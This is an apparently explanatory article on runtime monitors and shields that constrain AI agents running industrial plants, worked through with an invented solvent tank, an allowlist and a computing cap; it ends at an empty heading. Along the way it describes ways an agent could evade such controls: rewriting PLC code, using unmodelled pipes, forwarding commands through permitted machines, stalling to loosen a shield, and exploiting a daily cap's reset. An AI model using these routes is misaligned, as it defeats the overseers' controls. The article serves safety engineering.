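# Runtime safety monitors for AI agents that run industrial sites

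## An AI agent in charge of a plant, and the monitor that can overrule it

A runtime safety monitor watches another system while it runs and compares its behaviour with limits that people wrote down beforehand. On an industrial site, that system can be an AI agent. The agent is software, often built around a large language model, that chooses commands for the plant and can use software tools, networks and budgets to carry them out. It might raise the temperature of a reactor, start a pump or book computing time for a simulation. The monitor checks each action and, depending on its design, either warns a person or blocks the action.

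Process industries fitted automatic shutdown equipment long before anyone considered using language models to control plants. Engineers designed that equipment for failures such as a faulty controller mishandling the valve it is wired to. An AI agent with a network connection and a purchasing account can also send commands to machines at other companies' sites or rent computing power that nobody meant it to have, and the existing equipment was not designed to prevent either.

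### From the valve to the business office

The basic unit of plant control is the loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how it works. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target value called the setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve or motor changes the process to reduce the difference. For example, a level loop on a tank measures the volume and adjusts the flow through the inlet until the measurement matches the setpoint. Loops can be nested, with one supplying the setpoint of another, and they repeat in cycles of milliseconds to minutes. People are often too slow for this work, and a language model that needs several seconds to answer is too slow for the faster loops.

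The controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads the sensors, runs a stored program and drives the machines directly. Supervisory software sits above the PLCs, sends them setpoints and collects their data. This software is often a distributed control system (DCS) within a single plant, and a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system for pipelines and power grids, whose equipment is far apart. Operators use its screens to follow the process and change setpoints. The systems that schedule production sit above this layer, and the office network sits above them. Engineers commonly number these layers using the Purdue model.

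| Level | What sits there | What an AI agent with access could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Little directly, since the controllers above drive these devices |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Rewrite the control program |
| 2 | Supervisory software and operator screens for one process | Change setpoints, start and stop machines |
| 3 | Site-wide scheduling, maintenance planning, data archives | Decide what the plant makes and when |
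| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Place orders, rent computing, contact outside systems |

In December 2025 the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with seven partner agencies. They say that predictive models, which learn from plant data to forecast faults, typically work at levels 0 to 3, and that language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. They also write that operators "almost certainly should not" let language models make safety decisions. That warning applies to the monitor at least as much as to the agent, because a monitor makes only safety decisions.

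Some agents have already moved down to level 2. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language-model agents change setpoints on a working air-handling plant. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, had an agent write the recipes for a machine that coats mirrors with layers a few nanometres thick. Even without a monitor, the machine's layered control system limits what the agent can do. A PLC runs the vacuum and gas systems, and the workstation that carries out the agent's recipes can read the state of the vacuum but cannot control it. This is still research. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating and ventilation and classed none as ready for industry to adopt now.

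The levels also serve as barriers. NIST advises plants to set their firewalls to allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so a fault or an intruder in the office network has to get through several barriers to reach a PLC. An agent with tools at both level 2 and level 5 bypasses these barriers by design, because it can both read an email and change a setpoint. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing connection back in. That works for an AI system that only gives advice, but an agent that issues commands needs some path into the plant, and whoever builds that path has to decide what to allow through it.

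### Protection that does not trust the controller

Plants with dangerous processes have a second set of instruments whose only task is to stop the first set from causing an accident. The best-known form is the safety instrumented system, which uses sensors, a logic unit and valves or switches to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. On a tank of flammable liquid, this could be a level sensor, a logic unit and a valve that shuts the inlet, all separate from the loop that normally controls the level. The system does not take production targets into account. It covers only the hazards that engineers identified in a hazard analysis, a structured study of how the plant could do harm.

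The monitor's value depends on its independence from the agent. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains in its technical guidance on control systems that one fault can disable both the controller and the protection if they share a power supply, a sensor, a cable route or even a maintenance crew. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The remedies are physical separation and diversity, such as using different technology or a different manufacturer for each protective system.

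If a control system and its protection share a sensor, the plant can lose most of the protection's benefit. HSE allows companies to claim no better than one failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years, for a control system that they have not built to safety standards. Suppose each failure would cause an accident unless the protection works, and the protection fails on one demand in a hundred. If the two fail independently, an accident happens about once in 1,140 years. Now suppose one control failure in ten comes from a level sensor that both systems share, so the protection cannot detect the problem. Accidents then happen about once in 105 years. The plant has lost more than nine tenths of the benefit, even though the protective equipment is as reliable as before and still works in about nine control failures in ten.

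Protective systems of this kind mostly work in what HSE calls low demand mode, meaning they have to act no more than once a year. With the same protection, an agent that pushed the process to its threshold once a month would cause an accident about every eight years. Even a good safety instrumented system is therefore a poor substitute for checking the agent's commands earlier on.

Engineers accept degrees of independence between safety and control systems. Older safety instrumented systems had no connection to the rest of the plant. According to NIST, some newer designs exchange data with the control system or even share a device with it, but must still meet the same international standard. For weaker safeguards, which cut a risk by a factor of ten or less, HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* tells inspectors to expect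 independence between control and safety "wherever reasonably practicable". A software monitor for an AI agent might be credited with no more risk reduction than that, but under this guidance it should still be independent of the agent wherever reasonably practicable.

### Monitors, shields and fallbacks

Computer science has its own terms for this division of labour. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues, 2019) defines a monitor as a component that runs alongside a system to check it, and that engineers derive from a specification, a statement of the intended behaviour. The specification has to be precise enough for a machine to check, so "do not endanger the neighbours" has to be restated as something like "the volume in the tank stays below 90 cubic metres".

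Monitors differ first in what they do when they find a violation. Ahrendt and colleagues call a monitor passive if it leaves the system's behaviour largely unchanged and active if it changes that behaviour. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) distinguishes more finely between monitors that only flag a violation, monitors that let it happen and then repair the damage, and monitors that anticipate it and counter it before it happens. Which of these is good enough depends on whether the damage can be undone. Pumps can bring a tank back down from 91 cubic metres to 89, but nobody can recall a command that has already stopped a machine on another company's site.

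Plant engineers made similar distinctions in hardware. In HSE's terms, an alarm alerts an operator to something that needs attention, a trip acts automatically once the process has left its safe range, and an interlock blocks a control action that could start a hazard, whether the action comes from a person or from the control system. An alarm depends on the operator's response, and HSE's typical figure for an operator failing to take the right action is one time in ten. Exceptional care over training and alarm design can reduce that to about one in a hundred at best. With the typical figure, the calculation above gives one accident in about 114 years, hardly better than the trip with the shared sensor.

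A monitor that works like an interlock is called a shield. It acts before a command takes effect, and it allows, refuses or replaces that command. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) introduced the term in *Shield Synthesis*, where they attached shields to hardware designs too complex to verify in full. Their shield corrects an output only when it must, and as little as possible. It can be much simpler than the design it guards because it deals with only a handful of critical properties. That is also the main attraction of shields for AI, since nobody can verify a large language model line by line, but a program that compares a number with a limit is short enough to check. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review shields for agents that learn by trial and reward. Such a shield has to work out which commands remain safe given what the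 process may do next. The command has to wait for the answer, so a monitor that reads a log a minute later cannot be a shield.

A plant keeps running after a shield rejects the agent's command, so a tank that was filling goes on filling. The shield therefore needs a fallback, which is an action or a backup controller that takes over from the agent. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents propose ways to recover from a fault and test them in a simulation. If no safe plan appears within the time allowed, control passes to the plant's safety system. The right fallback depends on the process. Cutting the power or closing a valve is enough to make some equipment safe. Other processes need continued action, such as emergency cooling or the injection of a chemical that halts a reaction, and switching everything off could cause an accident.

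In the simplest case, the shield blocks out-of-bounds actions, meaning those beyond the machines, places, resources or operating range that the agent was given. Some bad actions are therefore allowed. Penkov and colleagues point out that a recipe can pass every check on their machine and still produce a poor mirror. The shield also blocks some actions that may hurt nobody, such as using an idle computer next door that the agent wasn't given.

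### Inside the agent's software or outside it

It also matters where the monitor runs. The weakest arrangement is an instruction in the agent's prompt, because it relies on the agent to comply and nobody else checks. A safety submodule, which is a monitor built as one part of the larger AI system, is stronger. But even a well-written submodule is vulnerable if it shares the agent's process, files and passwords, because a bug can crash both, and an agent that can edit code may be able to edit the check.

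Penkov and colleagues enforce the limits outside the agent, which has no safety logic of its own. The agent sends requests to the control application, which compares each one with the permissions attached to the agent's access key and then applies the same interlocks that bind a human at the operator panel. They describe the agent's capability as "bounded by construction rather than by instruction". They acknowledge that nobody has yet tried to break the separation on purpose, and that several rules, such as how fast the power may rise, exist only as written policy that the operator applies. The separation also isn't independence in the process industry's sense, because the same software enforces the limits and runs the machine.

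A monitor can also run on its own computer, with its own credentials, and still depend on the agent's data. If both read the same level sensor and the sensor sticks, both will have the wrong level. Separate code protects against an agent that misbehaves, but the monitor also needs separate measurements to protect against incorrect data about the plant.

### An invented plant with three limits

Take an invented solvent plant. It has 40 machines on its network, a tank that holds 100 cubic metres and a server room with 64 GPUs, the processors that run most AI software. An AI agent runs production. It sets flows and temperatures, starts and stops the machines, and uses the GPUs for forecasts and simulations. The owners give it three limits:

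- the tank must stay below 90 cubic metres;
- commands may go only to the 40 machines;
- computing must not exceed 1,000 GPU-hours a day, where one GPU running for one hour counts as one GPU-hour.

A single monitor could hold all three, which look like simple numbers or lists, but it would have to do something quite different for each. Joo and Kim's safety layer similarly has separate checks for the target of a command, the permitted range of a value and the total change over time.

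The tank limit applies to a physical state, so whether a command is safe depends on the volume in the tank. Opening the inlet is harmless at 40 cubic metres and a mistake at 89. The monitor therefore needs a trustworthy reading of the volume. It also needs to estimate how the volume will change, because a valve takes time to close and a monitor that waits for 90 will act too late. A leaking valve or a failed outlet pump can push the tank over the limit even when the agent sends no commands, so a monitor that only filters commands cannot guarantee this limit. It needs a fallback that acts on the plant.

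To enforce the second limit, the monitor checks only the address on each command against an allowlist of 40 entries, and refuses any command whose address is not listed. It needs no sensor, forecast or memory to do this. If every command has to pass through the monitor, the agent cannot directly reach a machine that is not on the list. It might still reach one indirectly if one of the 40 is a computer that forwards messages, because the list restricts only where the agent's commands are first sent.

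The computing cap limits the agent to 1,000 GPU-hours a day, so the monitor must keep a running count. A request for 64 GPU-hours is within the cap in the morning but would exceed it once the day's count reaches 950. The site's own 64 GPUs would use 1,536 GPU-hours if they ran all day, so the agent can break the cap with them alone after 15 hours and 38 minutes at full load. Jobs already running add to the count without a new command, so the fallback must be able to suspend them. The monitor must also reserve hours before it grants them. Otherwise, two requests for 30 GPU-hours that arrive together at a count of 950 could both pass and jointly break the cap. The monitor can count the use of GPUs that the agent rents from a cloud provider only if somebody connects the provider's meter to it.

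Whoever sets the cap also has to define "day." If the count resets at midnight, the agent can run all 64 GPUs without a break from 8:23 one morning until 3:37 the next afternoon and stay within the cap on both days. That is more than 31 hours at full load and just under 2,000 GPU-hours.

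## Theory: how a shield keeps a physical process within limits

The tank in the invented plant must hold less than 90 cubic metres. To see how early a shield has to act, suppose the inlet delivers 2 cubic metres a minute, the agent sends one command a minute, and nothing flows out. The valve takes 3 minutes to close, and the flow falls evenly from 2 cubic metres a minute to zero during that time. The flow averages 1 cubic metre a minute over those 3 minutes, so another 3 cubic metres enter the tank after the order to close.

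If the shield lets the agent fill the tank for one more minute, 2 cubic metres enter before the next command and 3 more while the valve closes. A tank holding 84 cubic metres therefore ends at 89, but one holding 85 ends at 90, which the rule forbids. So the shield must block further filling at 85 or above, although the written limit is 90.

The gap of 5 cubic metres is like a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance travelled while the driver reacts and while the car brakes. Real processes have many interacting quantities, so simple arithmetic isn't enough to work out the gap. Computer scientists and control engineers have developed several ways to calculate it.

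### Striking out the states that nobody can save

In shield synthesis, a computer works out the shield from the rules and a model of the plant. Bloem and colleagues did this for hardware designs, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to agents that learn by trial and reward. The model can be rough, but it has to include every possible outcome of each action. The computer treats the problem as a game in which the controller picks actions and the environment can respond with any outcome the model permits. The controller wins if the plant never enters a forbidden state.

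Each state of the invented tank consists of its volume and the position of its valve. The computer first removes every state at 90 cubic metres or above. It then removes every state from which every action leads to a removed state, and repeats this step until a round removes nothing. A closing valve lets in 1⅔ cubic metres in the first minute, 1 in the second and ⅓ in the third. With these inflows, the procedure gives the following results.

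| Lowest volume struck out | Valve fully open | One minute into closing | Two minutes into closing | Valve shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| After round 1 | 88⅓ | 89 | 89⅔ | 90 |
| After round 2 | 87⅓ | 88⅔ | 89⅔ | 90 |
| After round 3 | 87 | 88⅔ | 89⅔ | 90 |

A fourth round removes no more states. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the controller can always keep the tank below 90, whatever the environment does. The shield refuses any action that might lead out of this region. At 85, another minute of filling would bring the tank to 87 with the valve open, which is outside the region, so the shield refuses further filling at 85 or above, as before.

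Alshiekh and colleagues worked through a harder example, a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres a second when the valve is open, the outflow is between 0 and 1, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second would bring the level from 93 to 99. The 93-litre threshold came from the calculation, and an engineer would be unlikely to find all such thresholds by hand for a plant with dozens of interacting limits.

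Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks an action only if the process could then behave in a way that fits the model and leads to a violation that no later action could rule out. The shield always has an action it can permit, since every state in the winning region has at least one action that keeps the process inside that region.

A shield can sit in front of the agent and give it a list of safe actions, or sit behind it and replace unsafe ones. Placing it behind suits a language model that has finished training, because the agent needs no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent send a ranked list of actions, so that the shield can choose the highest-ranked safe one. They also warn that an agent trained with a shield behind it may go on choosing unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them. In that case, the plant needs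 the shield for as long as it uses the agent.

The original shields of Bloem and colleagues rely on violations being rare. After a violation, the shield may depart from the design's output for a fixed number of steps. If another violation occurs during that period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to stay close to the design's output. In the basic version, the shield never leaves this mode. An agent that repeatedly attempted unsafe actions could soon trigger it, and although the tank would stay safe, the agent might then have little control over the plant. Bloem and colleagues also describe a variant that handles repeated violations in the same way as the first, which seems the better choice for an agent.

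### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture starts from a controller that engineers already trust. Seto, Krogh and colleagues designed it so that companies could install new control software on a running system. Their 1998 paper, *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrates it on a process that deposits thin films in chip making. Lui Sha, one of the developers, set out the general idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) summarises the combined system as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

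A complex controller, which nobody has to verify, normally runs the plant. A simple controller stands by. It performs less well, but engineers have proved that it can keep the plant safe starting from any state in a set called the safety envelope. On every cycle, decision logic checks whether the plant is about to leave the envelope and, if so, hands control to the simple controller. Engineers have to verify the decision logic as well.

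Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, points out that the decision logic can carry out any command that leaves the plant in a state the simple controller can handle, without checking whether the command is correct. This matters for AI agents because people may be unable to tell whether an agent's production plan is good. One of Sha's examples is a morphine pump that a patient operates after surgery. Nobody can verify that the patient will use it correctly, but the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Another example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

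For the invented tank, the simple controller could be a program that shuts the inlet and keeps it shut. The switch would happen at 85 cubic metres, as with the synthesised shield. If the simple controller can use only a slower valve further upstream that takes 6 minutes to close, 6 cubic metres enter during closing and the switch has to happen at 82. Shield synthesis finds every state from which some strategy can keep the process within limits, while Simplex protects only the states from which its one fallback controller can do so. A plant that chooses Simplex accepts a somewhat smaller operating range in exchange for a fallback that engineers can test on its own and may have used for years.

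### Changing the command as little as possible

If the valve can stay partly open, the shield doesn't have to choose between full flow and none. It can reduce the flow just enough to keep the tank safe. Control engineers do this with a control barrier function, which assigns a number h(x) to every state x of the plant. The number is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The shield accepts a command u if

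∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x).

Here f(x) is the rate at which the state changes when the command is zero, and g(x) describes how strongly the command affects that rate. The gradient ∇h(x) gives the change in h for a small change in each part of the state, so the left side is the rate at which h changes. The engineer chooses the positive constant α. The inequality limits how fast h can fall. This limit shrinks as h approaches zero, and at zero h cannot fall at all, so a plant that starts in a safe state stays in one. When the agent's command violates the inequality, the shield instead sends the closest command that satisfies it.

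If the valve reacted instantly, h could be 90 minus the volume, with the inflow as the command. The inequality would then limit the inflow to α times the remaining space. With α at 0.2 per minute, the shield allows the full 2 cubic metres a minute up to a volume of 80, 1 at 85 and 0.4 at 88. The volume approaches 90 without reaching it.

A slow valve makes this choice of h risky. With α at 1, the shield would allow full flow up to 88 cubic metres, and the tank would then reach 91 while the valve closed. To prevent this, the engineer can use h = 90 − v − 0.75q², where v is the volume, q is the current flow, and 0.75q² is the volume that still enters if the valve starts closing now, which is 3 cubic metres at full flow. The inequality also assumes that the shield can intervene at any moment. If it can send only one command a minute, it must leave room for another 2 cubic metres, which brings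 the threshold at full flow back to 85. Finding a suitable h is easy for a tank, but for a large plant it can be the hardest part of the work, because the inequality must always have a solution that the valves and motors can deliver.

A predictive safety filter plans ahead instead of using such a formula. Every minute it uses a model of the plant to search for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to what the agent asked for, never breaks the limit, and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a shut valve with the volume below 90. It carries out the first command and then searches again. If a later search fails, the filter follows the rest of the previous plan, which still works. Suppose a tank is at 86 with the valve fully open, and the agent asks to keep it open. The filter would lower the flow to about 1.69 cubic metres a minute over the next minute, because a full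 closure starting after that would still end just below 90. The agent gets most of what it asked for, but the filter has to finish its search before each command is due.

### The valve wears out

Now suppose that wear slows the valve, so it takes 8 minutes to close. The average flow during closing is still 1 cubic metre a minute, so 8 cubic metres enter instead of 3. The shield lets the agent fill when the level is just under 85. The level is just under 87 at the next command and ends just under 95. The rules are unchanged, the agent follows them, and the shield runs as designed, but the threshold should be 80 for the slower valve.

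Every design above has this weakness, because each relies on the 3-minute closing time. Shield synthesis includes it in the model, Simplex uses it to determine the safety envelope, and the barrier function uses it to derive the factor 0.75, which should now be 2. Alshiekh and colleagues make the limitation explicit in their game. If the plant does something the model rules out, the controller wins, so the synthesis does not cover that case. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since no shield could handle every conceivable plant, but the guarantee no longer holds once the plant behaves in a way the shield's designers left out.

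Four premises stand behind the guarantee of any shield on a physical process:

- the model covers everything the plant can do, including its worst behaviour;
- the shield receives measurements that are accurate and recent enough;
- the fallback is always available, acts in time and is itself safe;
- every action that can affect the limit has to pass through the shield.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) address the first premise in *RSimplex*. They note that Simplex may fail when physical damage changes how the plant responds, because engineers calculated the safety envelope for an undamaged plant. Their version adds a component that continually estimates how far the plant's behaviour has drifted from the model. If the estimate crosses a threshold, a more robust controller takes over, even if the plant is still inside the envelope. The proof requires known bounds on the damage and a minimum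 time between failures. It also assumes no sensor or actuator fails, so it wouldn't cover the worn valve.

Comparing the plant with the model early enough could still help with the valve. During the first minute of closing, a healthy valve lets in 1.67 cubic metres and the worn one 1.88. A difference of 0.2 in a tank of 100 is easy to miss, and by then the valve is already closing as fast as it can. But if the agent had closed the same valve at a volume of 40 on the previous day, 8 cubic metres would have entered instead of a healthy valve's 3. A monitor that recorded this could have lowered the threshold to 80 before the next day's closure.

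Measurement errors also reduce the usable volume. If the level sensor can read 1 cubic metre too low, the shield must stop the filling at a reading of 84. If the reading is also a minute old, the tank may have gained another 2 cubic metres and the threshold falls to 82. Margins like these work only for errors of a known size. If the sensor sticks at 60, the shield will keep approving filling until the tank overflows.

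Sha lists conditions that engineers should verify for the fallback. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller, which must run on time and keep working through every fault the engineers planned for. For the tank, engineers also need to know whether shutting the inlet is safe for the equipment that feeds it. If an upstream pump overheats when it runs against a closed valve, the fallback will damage the pump while protecting the tank.

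Of these premises, a capable agent is most likely to break the last. The model of the tank has one inlet and one valve. If the agent can open a connecting pipe from a neighbouring tank, or rewrite the program of the PLC that moves the valve, it can fill the tank in ways the calculation doesn't cover. The guarantee is strong only because its scope is narrow. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the same trade-off for language models in schools and therapy, where safeguards offer either broad coverage with weak enforcement or strong enforcement within a limited scope.

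### When every action carries some risk

To allow for wear, an engineer could put the 8-minute closing time into the model from the start, but the agent would then lose 5 cubic metres of usable volume even while the valve is new. Including rarer faults can restrict the agent much more. If the model allows for the valve sticking fully open, the tank could keep filling indefinitely from any state with an open inlet. The elimination would remove all those states, so the shield would never let the agent fill the tank.

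*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) responds by giving each outcome a probability. Its model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state. For each action a, the computer finds r(a), the lowest probability of an accident that is still achievable after that action. The lowest r(a) among the available actions is called r*. The shield allows a if δ · r(a) ≤ r*, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ at 1, it allows only the safest action. With δ at 0.5, it allows any action with at most twice the lowest achievable risk, and with δ at 0, it blocks nothing.

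The threshold is relative so that the shield always allows at least the safest action. If it instead refused every action with a risk above, say, one in a thousand, it might reach a state in which it had to refuse them all. Jansen and colleagues also calculate the risk only over the next few steps, because errors in the model add up over longer periods. As a result, the shield can miss a danger that develops slowly. On the invented tank, a shield that looked only one minute ahead would allow filling at 87.9 because the level would be 89.9 a minute later, but the level would then rise to 92.9 as the valve closed.

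However, a relative threshold doesn't cap the total risk. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the safest course carries a 10 percent risk of an accident, and the agent has two opportunities to take an extra 10 percent risk. Each time, taking the extra risk raises the lowest achievable risk from 10 to 19 percent. That is less than double, so a shield with δ at 0.5 allows it both times, and the total risk reaches 27.1 percent. An agent on an industrial site makes thousands of decisions, so many small permitted risks could add up to a large one.

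Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can fully solve this problem. Suppose a coin toss puts the agent in one of two situations. In each, it can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes an accident, and the owners accept an overall risk of 50 percent. An agent is within the limit if it would choose the harmful action in only one of the situations, but not if it would do so in both. The shield detects only the situation that came up, so it cannot determine what the agent would have done in the other. Blocking the harmful action may interfere with an agent that was within the limit, but if the shield allows the action in both situations, the risk can reach 100 percent. The same problem can arise for any accepted risk above zero and below 100 percent, so a shield for such a limit must either interfere with some acceptable agents or let some unacceptable ones through.

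In an industrial plant, a shield that interferes too much is usually better than one that interferes too little. Heck and colleagues describe a way to make a shield interfere less often. Their shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the agent's past choices and permits each one if the total risk, calculated over the whole model, stays within the limit. The order matters, because a permission granted early can use up risk allowance that a more useful action would have needed later. The shield may be updated only between runs. Heck and colleagues prove that updating it in the middle of a run can let unsafe behaviour through even if every version is safe on its own. This is a problem for a plant that runs for months without a break, because its shield can't be updated during that time.

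### Too cautious, or stuck

Even without probabilities, a shield is often stricter than the real plant requires. The threshold of 85 cubic metres assumes no outflow. If an outlet steadily drains 1 cubic metre a minute, the agent could safely keep filling up to 88.25. The lower threshold protects against the outlet stopping, which is sensible if the outlet pump sometimes fails but wasteful if the outlet is a plain pipe that has never blocked. Too much caution can also become a safety problem, because it gives people a reason to loosen or switch off a shield that keeps stopping production.

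Jansen and colleagues propose a shield that loosens automatically when the agent stops making progress. The shield lowers δ, which allows riskier actions, until progress resumes. This is reasonable for a simple learning program that has got stuck, but it gives a more capable agent an incentive to stall in order to get a looser shield.

A shield can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving the agent no permitted action, which is called deadlock. Alshiekh and colleagues rule this out for a single shield with a correct model, but it can still happen when different teams build shields for different rules. Suppose the invented tank's maintenance team adds a separate shield to enforce a rule that the valve, once open, must stay open for at least 3 minutes. The agent opens the valve at 84 cubic metres, which the volume shield allows. A minute later the tank is at 86. The volume shield now requires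 the valve to close and the maintenance shield requires it to stay open, so the agent has no permitted command. If the maintenance rule takes priority, the tank ends at 93.

The solution is to calculate a single shield from both rules. Three minutes of filling add 6 cubic metres and the closing valve adds 3, so a joint shield would block the valve from opening at 81 cubic metres or above, and the conflict would never arise. The calculation gets harder with each added rule because the number of combined states multiplies. A site with hundreds of rules will probably have to split them among several shields and decide in advance which rule takes priority when two conflict.

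A shield may also have no safe action to allow if the plant starts outside the winning region. For example, a worker might use a hose to fill the tank to 88 just before the agent's shift, while the inlet valve is open. According to the model, no action can then keep the volume below 90. Refusing every command would leave the valve open, so the shield needs a fallback, such as taking the least dangerous action and sounding an alarm.

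### Learned models and incomplete measurements

Most of the guarantees so far assume an accurate model, which few plants have. Much recent research therefore focuses on building shields from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by learning the decision process itself. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn from recorded data. This suits industry, since operators don't want an agent to learn by causing accidents such as tank overflows.

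Data can support only limited claims about rare events. If the records show 300 closings of the valve, all on time, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A cautious shield design would have to allow for that rate, which means an average of one failure every ten days if the agent closes the valve ten times a day. More records narrow the range, but only if the valve hasn't changed in the meantime, so records from a new valve are little help in estimating its failure rate after five years of wear.

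Other work deals with measurements that are late or noisy. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends classical shields to delayed observations. A shield with old data has to consider several possible current states, and it can guarantee safety only if the action is safe in all of them. Suppose the invented tank's outlet draws between 0 and 1 cubic metre a minute. If the reading a minute ago was 83 and the inlet has been open since, the volume is now between 84 and 85, so the shield has to plan for 85 and refuse the action.

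*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a shield that uses uncertain sensor readings to shift the agent's choices towards safer actions, rather than sorting actions strictly into safe and unsafe. This reduces over-caution when a sensor is slightly unreliable. But the shield balances safety against reward, so it is poorly suited to limits the plant must never cross.

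Learned models also have a weakness that more data may not remove. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that use a learned model to predict the consequences of their actions, explains that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. On the invented tank, an agent that earns more by storing more solvent will spend much of its time just below the threshold. An underestimate of the closing time does damage there, even if the model is accurate on average. The problem gets worse if the agent and the shield use the same learned model, because the agent will tend to choose actions that the model wrongly rates as safe, and the shield will approve them for the same reason.

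## Theory: which rules a monitor can enforce, and how often a fallible one errs

The shield on the invented tank relies on calculations about volumes and valves. The plant's other two limits, on which machines the agent may command and how much computing it may use, involve hardly any physics. They raise a different difficulty, which is that no monitor, however fast and well informed, can enforce every sensible rule an owner might write. For some other rules, the best available monitor makes mistakes, and even a low error rate adds up over a year of operation.

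### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the agent

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of a monitor that watches a system step by step and halts it just before a step that would break the rule. The monitor knows what the system has done so far. It doesn't know what the system will do next, or what it might have done instead. Schneider shows that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if three things hold:

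- anyone could tell whether a run of the system breaks the rule by looking at that run alone;
- once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can make up for it;
- every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a safety property, even if breaking it would injure no one. For example, "never print on yellow paper" is a safety property.

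The allowlist of 40 machines qualifies because a command to any other machine breaks the rule as soon as the agent sends it. A rule can also depend on the past. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, and the monitor only has to record whether the program has read one. At a plant, a similar rule could forbid the agent from starting a machine after a maintenance worker has locked it.

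"The agent must eventually finish every batch it starts" is not a safety property. However long a batch has been waiting, the agent could still finish it, so the monitor never has a reason to step in. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but it can't make the seller deliver.

A monitor can't enforce some rules because a single run doesn't contain enough information. Schneider's example is information flow, or rules about what somebody could infer from watching a system. Whether a secret leaks depends on whether the output would have changed if the secret had been different, which a record of one run can't show. The rule "Do not affect machines elsewhere" has the same problem. If the agent emails a neighbouring site and a compressor there slows down ten minutes later, the record looks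 the same whether the email caused the slowdown or the compressor was due to slow down anyway.

The owners can still enforce a stricter rule that implies the one they care about, such as a ban on all messages leaving the site. Schneider notes that monitors sold as protection against information leaks work this way. But the stricter rule also forbids harmless actions, and in the extreme case it forbids everything.

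Even when a monitor can enforce a rule, the rule's effectiveness depends on how well its terms match the real system. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels" of the system, and the rule has to cover them all. The allowlist likewise covers only the channels that somebody has recognised as ways to command a machine.

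Monitors that only stop actions can be combined without conflict. If one enforces the allowlist and another the computing cap, together they enforce both rules, because stopping an action can't break either. This didn't hold for the tank's two conflicting shields, because doing nothing there also broke a rule.

### Monitors that hold back or insert commands

A monitor could do more than stop the system. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can also drop single commands, insert new ones, or do both. It calls the last and most powerful kind an edit automaton. The paper also sets two standards for any monitor. A monitor is sound if everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeyed the rule. A monitor can be sound for any rule in the paper's theory by letting nothing out, so the difficulty is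 in being transparent as well.

An edit automaton can enforce some rules that are not safety properties by holding commands back. For example, a rule might require that a manager's confirmation follow every purchase order. The automaton queues each order and releases it when the confirmation arrives. If none arrives, the order is never sent. This works for commands that can wait, which usually includes purchase orders but never a command to start emergency cooling.

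Researchers have also applied edit automata to PLCs. *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs* (2020) derives an automaton from a PLC's correct program. The automaton holds the PLC to that program's behaviour even after an attacker has corrupted the PLC, and inserts the right commands when the PLC fails to send them. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) develops the same approach, with automata that allow, suppress or insert a PLC's actions. This protection is strong, but it needs a correct program to compare against, and an AI agent doesn't have one. If the owners had a program that gave the right command in every situation, they could run the plant with it instead of the agent.

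### Events that a monitor can see but not prevent

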